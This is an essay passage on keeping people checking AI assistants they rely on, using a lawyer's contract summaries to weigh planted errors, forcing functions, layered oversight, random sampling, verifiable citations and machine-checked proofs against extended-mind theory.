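The loss of skill also makes checking look pointless. If an undetected error wastes about 1,000 minutes, as before, each comparison now saves her 16 minutes on average (0.032 × 0.5 × 1,000) but takes 20, so she has reason to stop again. With her old skill, the same comparison would save nearly 26 minutes and be worth making. She would have to practise for a while, spending more time on checks than they saved, before checking became worthwhile again, and she can't see this from her results.

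### What nobody can reconstruct

Even a person with the skill and time to check an old result can do so only if the material behind it survives. If the firm kept the contract, the lawyer can redo a comparison years later in 20 minutes. A memo that the assistant wrote from web pages is harder to check if those pages have since changed. To reconstruct it, she would need the original pages, her original question and the same version of the model. Asking again may produce a different answer, and the company may have withdrawn the model.

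Bainbridge saw an early form of this problem. If a computer makes decisions by methods the operator can't follow, an operator who disagrees can't find where the disagreement begins. Bainbridge thought computers might therefore have to use methods people can follow, even when other methods are technically more efficient.

People who work something out for themselves also remember part of how they did it, and they may remember less when AI helps. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who wrote programs with AI and 26 who wrote them without it. Right after the session, 24 per cent of the AI group and 4 per cent of the others could not recall a single line of their own code. In a later test, the figures were 41 and 4 per cent.

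A better-known study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Margondai and colleagues report that, in the first session, 83 per cent of the ChatGPT group couldn't quote accurately from the essay they had just written. The ChatGPT group also had the weakest connectivity between brain regions. The study was a preprint, and a published comment by Kohrs and colleagues (2026) documents problems with its analysis and reporting. Margondai and colleagues treat it as suggestive at most.

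Some participants later switched conditions. According to Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'*, those who switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided had weaker memory-related signals than those who switched from writing unaided to ChatGPT. This comparison can't isolate a lasting effect, because the groups differed both in what they had done before and in what they were doing at the time. Kosmyna stressed that the findings were preliminary and did not show permanent damage.

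A programmer who forgets a line of code can look it up in the file. The file is less likely to record the reasons behind the code, such as why the programmer rejected a simpler method. A programmer who chose the method may remember the reason or be able to work it out again. If the model chose it and nobody asked why, the programmer never learned the reason, and someone has to solve the problem from scratch to find out whether the choice was sound.

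The lawyer's files are more complete than most, because the firm has kept every contract and summary. She can confirm within 20 minutes that the assistant left out the clause in her client's contract. By checking a sample of the other files, she could estimate how many have the same fault, but not which ones. To find them all, she would have to read two years of contracts. At 1,000 contracts a month and 20 minutes each, that is 24,000 contracts and 8,000 hours.

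## Which arrangements keep people checking, and do they undo the coupling?

The lawyer's firm would not face 8,000 hours of reading if she had kept comparing a few summaries a week with their contracts. Designers, employers and philosophers have proposed several ways to keep people checking. For each, we can ask how it works, whether any evidence supports it, and whether the tool can remain part of the user's thinking. The last question arises because a tool no longer meets the condition of automatic endorsement if the user scrutinises every output.

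### Planting errors

Airports plant false threats among real luggage. Clark retells the philosopher Krist Vaesen's example of Sissi, who operates a luggage scanner. The work is boring, and she can miss a suspicious object when her attention lapses. A newer scanner occasionally projects an image of a suspicious object that isn't there, which helps keep her alert and lets her supervisors see how alert she is. Vaesen used the example in 2011 to argue that people can know something without deserving the credit for it. If Sissi spots a real bomb, she may owe her success mainly to the scanner.

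Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, concluded that managers should use field data on projected images to judge a screener only if they pool many results and the image set is large and representative. Even then, the data show how often screeners find projected threats, but can hardly show whether they find more real bombs, because real bombs are so rare.

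Laboratory work gives some support. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to help people find rare targets. Several failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked. The benefit carried over when targets became rare again and people got no feedback.

The law firm could borrow the method. Suppose a colleague alters 30 of the summaries that the lawyer is about to compare with their contracts, and she finds 24 of the changes. Her estimated catch rate for errors of this kind is 80 per cent, although with only 30 trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 61 to 92 per cent. Earlier, we saw that a lawyer whose skill had faded didn't notice that the assistant had become worse, because she found as many errors as before. Planting errors would help with this problem,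 since the firm would know how many planted errors there were to find. But they have to resemble the assistant's real mistakes. If the colleague only changes dates, the lawyer may only get better at spotting wrong dates.

Clark leaves open whether Sissi and her scanner form an extended mind, because their partnership is temporary and tied to one place, while Otto carries his notebook everywhere. He adds that someone could carry a similar device, such as a phone that buzzes faintly near a certain kind of shop. Over time, its owner could seem to "just know" when to linger.

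We see a different difficulty for the lawyer. If planted errors could turn up in any summary, she would stop trusting the summaries as she read them. Similarly, if Otto knew that a friend had falsified one entry in 30 in his notebook to keep him alert, he would stop believing addresses on reading them, and the notebook would no longer work for him like memory. The firm can avoid this by planting errors only in the summaries the lawyer has already set aside to compare. She can then go on trusting the others, but the firm won't learn whether she would notice a mistake in a summary she wasn't checking.

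### Tools that the user notices

Michael Wheeler would rather change how the tool appears to its user. In *The reappearing tool* (2018), he starts from the observation that AI systems sometimes classify things differently from people. In one experiment he describes, researchers altered pictures of cars so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, but a network that had recognised the originals no longer classified the altered pictures as cars. If a tool is so smooth to use that its user doesn't notice it, the user may act on an odd classification without considering it. And if the tool is part of the user's mind, the classification may count as one of the user's unconscious beliefs, and others may hold the user responsible for it.

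Wheeler gives a milder example in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*. Researchers fitted a supermarket trolley with a display that showed which of three health categories a product belonged to, and this changed what shoppers bought. Wheeler imagines a version that has learned its categories from examples and shows them as colours. A shopper who responds to the colours without thinking might buy unhealthy snacks, believing they are good for her.

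Wheeler wants tools that people notice but that don't constantly interrupt them. His models are road signs and the spoken directions of a map application, which drivers notice, and can therefore question, while they carry on driving. He compares such tools to music, which attracts attention even when nothing has gone wrong, and contrasts them with muzak, the background music that a company designed for workers to hear without listening.

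This is a philosopher's proposal, and Wheeler calls part of it speculative. Spoken directions are also unusually easy to check, because a driver who hears "turn right" can see through the windscreen that there is a river on the right. The lawyer reads her assistant's summaries silently and has nothing comparable in view. If the assistant read them aloud, she would notice them more, but she would be no better at telling which were wrong. For that, she would need to see each clause beside the sentence that summarises it.

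It is also hard to decide when the tool should attract attention. A map application announces every turn, but users would soon ignore an assistant that announced every sentence. Suppose the assistant marks 100 of 1,000 summaries as doubtful, including 35 of the 50 faulty ones. If the lawyer compares those 100 with their contracts and catches 80 per cent of the errors, she finds 28, whereas checking 100 at random would find about four. But 15 faulty summaries remain unmarked, and she now has less reason to open those contracts, because only 1.7 per cent of the unmarked summaries are wrong. The unmarked errors may include the cases that worry Wheeler, in which the system classifies something oddly and gives no sign of doubt.

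Wheeler accepts that his proposal may undo the coupling. If a tool can be part of the mind only while it goes unnoticed, then a tool designed to be noticed produces an "embedded" mind, which relies on outside things without including them. He assumes this requirement without defending it. We found earlier that the case for it is weak, and without it the lawyer can notice the assistant and still think with it. The coupling would end if the lawyer distrusted most of the assistant's output, but people can notice something, such as a road sign, without distrusting it.

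### Pausing, and judging first

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make people stop or think before the AI's output can influence them. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021), an early experiment with 199 people, tested designs that made people wait for an AI's suggestion, ask for it, or reach their own decision first. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they just got the suggestion with an explanation. However, they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

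That experiment predates current chatbots. In Shaw and Nave's more recent results, people with unlimited time followed a chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people with 30 seconds per problem. Having more time isn't the same as having to wait, but the result suggests that a pause will do little for people who don't want to use it. Feedback and payment had a much clearer effect.

Yang and Ma (2026) also object, in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, that a prompt to think again assumes people know when a question is beyond their expertise, and professionals often don't. A contract lawyer may feel confident reading a clause about tax, because it is in a contract and uses familiar words, yet be unable to tell whether the assistant has explained the tax rule correctly. They call this "professional domain drift" and propose giving the model a profile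 of the user's strong, mixed and weak subjects, so that it adds more warnings where the user is less able to judge.

The pilot tested this on four language models with questions from a standard test. When the profile described a specialist in language technology, the models intervened on only one of 30 computing questions but on 27 of 30 humanities questions. When it described a literature professor, they intervened on all 30 computing questions and none of the 30 humanities questions. The models evidently followed the profile. But the pilot measured only when the models intervened, so it can't show whether anyone would check more carefully as a result.

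The design also would not help the lawyer much with ordinary contracts. Contracts would be a strong subject in her profile, so the assistant would give few warnings about them. She can judge a notice period, but she accepts the wrong one because she hasn't read the contract.

Judging first lets people form their own opinion before the AI can influence it. This takes little extra effort when they already have the evidence in front of them, as when a radiologist studies a scan before turning on the software. The lawyer, though, would have to read every contract, so the summaries would save her no time. She could instead take a minute to write down what she expects a contract to contain. But if the summary wrongly gives the usual term in place of an unusual one, her guess will only make her more confident in the mistake.

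Waiting for the AI's answer need not affect the coupling, since Otto also has to wait while he finds the right page in his notebook. Judging first does affect it, because a person who always reaches a verdict before looking at the AI's answer is using the AI as a second opinion. The AI may still be part of the person's thinking, but the person doesn't believe its answer as soon as they see it.

### Leaving the check to someone else

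Someone other than the lawyer can do the checking. Baum and Laux consider cases in which the only plausible overseer of each decision is the person who already works with the system and may therefore lack the distance to judge it. One of their remedies is to add overseers at other levels. Real-time overseers watch individual decisions, systemic overseers look for patterns across many of them, and compliance overseers make sure the organisation follows the law and its own rules.

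Gaube and colleagues illustrate these levels with a hospital. A radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can require the designer to retrain the system. In the law firm, the lawyer could use the summaries while a colleague who doesn't use the assistant checks a random sample of them against the contracts. A partner could decide whether to suspend the assistant.

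This arrangement disturbs the coupling least of those considered so far. The lawyer can go on believing the summaries, and her colleague, who learned to read contracts without the assistant, is less likely to have inherited its errors. The firm then checks its results even though the lawyer who relies on them does not.

Baum and Laux distinguish review that can still stop an output from review that can only improve later ones. If the colleague reads the sample at the end of the month, the review protects only future clients, because the current ones already have their advice. The review can still prevent harm if the firm holds the advice back until the colleague has finished, even if that takes a week.

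Neither source tests how well such layers perform. Baum and Laux say their remedies don't remove the tension in the frontline role, and Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. A colleague who finds ten errors a month but has nobody to report them to would be in that position.

The arrangement also brings back the philosophical problem of Temp, whose beliefs about the temperature were reliable only because of a helper he didn't know about. A lawyer who has never heard of her colleague's checks is in a somewhat similar position. If the colleague goes on leave, more of the lawyer's advice will be wrong without her knowing. The firm can reduce this problem by sending her the results of the checks every month, including any summary she relied on that the colleague found to be wrong. This is close to Baum and Laux's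 other remedy, showing people where their judgement disagrees with an independent benchmark.

### What a clean sample shows

The firm still has to decide how many contracts the colleague should read. Suppose she checks 300 randomly chosen summaries against the contracts and finds no errors. If 1 per cent of the assistant's summaries were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The firm can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent.

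This assumes she catches every error. If she catches only 80 per cent, she finds errors at 0.8 times the true rate, so the limit rises to about 1.25 per cent (1/0.8). The table gives the limits for other results.

| Errors found in 300 comparisons | Upper limit if she catches every error | Upper limit if she catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.25% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 3.2% |

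In our earlier example, where a comparison takes 20 minutes and an undetected error wastes about 1,000 minutes, checking every summary saved time only if more than 2.5 per cent were wrong. If the colleague finds no errors or one, the firm can be fairly confident that it doesn't need to check everything. If she finds two, it can't quite rule out that it should check everything. Checking the sample takes 100 hours, compared with 333 for all 1,000 contracts.

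Planting errors is one way to estimate the 80 per cent figure. If she found 24 of 30 planted errors, her true catch rate could be as low as 61 per cent. At that rate, a clean sample would only put the error rate below about 1.6 per cent, which is still low enough for the firm's purpose.

A clean sample is much weaker evidence about errors that are rare but serious. Suppose one summary in 2,000 omits a clause that makes the client liable without limit, and that each such omission takes 100,000 minutes, or most of a year's work, to put right. A sample of 300 summaries has an 86 per cent chance of containing no such omission (0.9995^300 ≈ 0.86). Yet if comparing a summary with its contract takes 20 minutes and catches 80 per cent of these omissions, it saves 40 minutes on average, so it would be worth doing for every contract. Searching each contract only for liability clauses would be better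 still, because it might take two minutes.

The other weakness is that the sample covers only the version of the assistant that wrote those summaries, and its maker may replace that version the next day. Spreading the comparisons over the month helps a great deal. If the colleague read all 300 contracts at the start of the month, nobody would check again for weeks. If she spread them out, she would make about 15 comparisons each working day. Then, if an update raised the error rate to 10 per cent, she would have about a 2 per cent chance of finding no errors in the next three working days (0.92^45 ≈ 0.02).

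Random sampling is easy to combine with coupling if a colleague does it. If the lawyer reads the 300 contracts herself, she still trusts the other 700 summaries, but she is a less clear example of someone who believes what the assistant delivers.

### Answers that are cheap to verify

All these costs depend on a comparison taking 20 minutes. Some answers take much less time to verify than to produce. Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051 is tedious by hand, but checking that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. The person checking doesn't need to know how someone found the numbers, or whether that person is usually right.

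Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that an AI system's explanation helps someone make better decisions only if it lets them verify the answer. Suppose an assistant tells a lawyer that a contract's notice period is 60 days because the parties wanted flexibility. This sounds reasonable but gives her nothing to check. If the assistant instead quotes the relevant line and gives the page number, she can look it up in half a minute.

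If a summary makes ten statements and each has such a reference, she can verify them all in about five minutes instead of 20. This method misses clauses that the summary leaves out, because an omission has no reference to follow. Suppose omissions are half of all errors and she catches 80 per cent of the rest, or 40 per cent of the total. At an error rate of 2 per cent, each five-minute check saves eight minutes on average (0.02 × 0.4 × 1,000), so it is worth doing. A full comparison saves 16 minutes but takes 20. Quicker checks can therefore remain worthwhile when the tool makes too few errors to justify thorough ones.

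Mathematics has gone furthest in this direction. A language model can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer test every step against fixed rules of logic. This is checking in our sense, because the test does not depend on how reliable the model is. A proof that passed would be just as trustworthy if the model were wrong nine times out of ten.

But Lean only checks that a proof establishes its formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement means the same as the intended theorem. For example, if a mistake in a definition means that no number has a certain property, a theorem about all numbers with that property is easy to prove. Reading a statement and its definitions takes expertise, but it is usually much less work than reading the proof.

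If a model gives its proof only in ordinary prose, a mathematician has to read and judge every step. If checking each proof took a specialist a week, 100 proofs would take one person about two years, and the model could presumably write more in the meantime.

For the mathematician, machine-checked proofs remove most of the conflict between checking and coupling. She can accept a result as soon as it passes, much as Otto accepts an address from his notebook, because a program has already checked the proof. She may not understand why the theorem is true, which may matter on the strictest views of knowledge. But she relies on a check that would have exposed an error in the proof, while Otto trusts his notebook without one. The lawyer can get such a check for only a few of her questions. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in a contract, but not that the summary mentions everything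 a client needs to know.

### Hygiene and co-regulation

The remaining proposals are broader. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark argues that recognising ourselves as builders of hybrid thinking systems should change how we see the threats and promises of AI. He calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", which we take to mean care about what we allow into our extended minds.

His earlier work gives some idea of what this might involve. In 2015 he suggested that conscious scrutiny matters because it lets people examine their own thinking and pass on better methods. Schools can teach students to test their beliefs and sources as well as learn facts. Clark reports Pritchard's view that this helps students cope when conditions change. For the lawyer, good hygiene might mean asking whether the assistant has changed since she last tested it, and always reading the original text of any clause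 that could ruin a client.

Clark has also argued against too much scrutiny. Wheeler quotes a 2018 paper by Clark, Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos, which compares the best mind-extending tools to guests who join a party without being "constantly stopped" and asked for identification. This is consistent with hygiene, since people can check a tool once and then use it without checking again. But an update may change the tool, so the earlier check may no longer apply. Hygiene also depends on people keeping up a habit that, as we have seen, tends to fade when they seldom find anything wrong. We know of no experiment that tests hygiene as a remedy.

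Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, give design more of the responsibility. They argue that AI is becoming part of the self, and that we can't make it safe by treating it as a separate agent and constraining it from outside, because a tool that shapes how people think also shapes how they supervise it. They propose "cognitive co-regulation", in which the person and the AI system influence and limit each other. In practice, the system should show its sources where possible, communicate its uncertainty, make it easy to compare sources, and prompt users to verify when the stakes are high.

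We think these features are sensible, and most of them resemble arrangements already discussed. We are less sure that they replace outside control. If the assistant decides when the stakes are high, the lawyer depends on it to tell her when to use her own judgment. Someone other than the assistant has to check whether its prompts come at the right moments, which is ordinary external oversight.

Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework and that its main concepts are hard to measure. One measure they suggest is how far a person's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions, but this alone can't separate good judgement from bad. Suppose 50 of an assistant's 1,000 summaries are faulty. A lawyer who rejects those 50 differs from the assistant as often as one who rejects 50 sound summaries, but only the first protects her clients. The paper cites a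 distinction that would help: relying on an AI system too often or too seldom is a different problem from failing to recognise which cases it handles better than the person.

Of these proposals, co-regulation is the most directly aimed at keeping both the coupling and the checking. Whether it works depends on how often the prompts appear. If the assistant asks the lawyer to verify 20 summaries a month, she can trust the others by default, but if it asks about every summary, she will probably either stop trusting it or start ignoring the prompts.

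### Taking turns

Perhaps a person doesn't need to couple with a tool and check it at the same time. The lawyer could rely on the assistant from Monday to Thursday and compare its summaries with the contracts on Friday.

The theory allows for this. Clark says that active care works against the extended mind only "temporarily", and he describes the brain as assembling inner and outer resources into temporary groups to solve a problem. Wheeler also accepts minds that grow and shrink. He describes blind people who wear a camera that turns images into vibrations on the skin. After some practice, they notice the objects in front of them rather than the vibrations. Some can deliberately attend to the vibrations, but they then stop experiencing the objects until they switch back.

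Robert Rupert, whom Wheeler discusses, would object that a mind consists of parts that persist in fairly stable relations, so a tool that comes and goes isn't part of it. But Rupert's view excludes most tools whether or not anyone checks them, so the objection isn't specific to alternating between relying on a tool and inspecting it. Lasting beliefs like Otto's depend on how the person is generally disposed to use the tool, and an hour of inspection on Friday needn't change that disposition.

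Whether taking turns protects the clients depends first on what prompts the lawyer to check. If she waits until something seems wrong, she will rarely check the plausible errors that most need it. Checking on a fixed schedule or at random avoids this problem.

The turns also have to be short enough. With about 50 summaries each working day, an update that raises the error rate to 10 per cent produces five faulty summaries a day. If someone checks 15 summaries daily, about 15 faulty ones will probably go out before the problem shows. If the lawyer checks once a month and the update comes just after a check, about 100 faulty ones will go out before she looks again.

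Finally, working without a tool isn't the same as checking it. The Polish endoscopists discussed earlier took turns with the AI software in a sense, because their hospitals used it on some days and not on others. Their unaided days gave them practice but didn't test the software. If the lawyer spends her Fridays reading contracts unaided, she will keep up her reading, but she will learn how reliable the assistant is only if she also reads its summaries of the same contracts.
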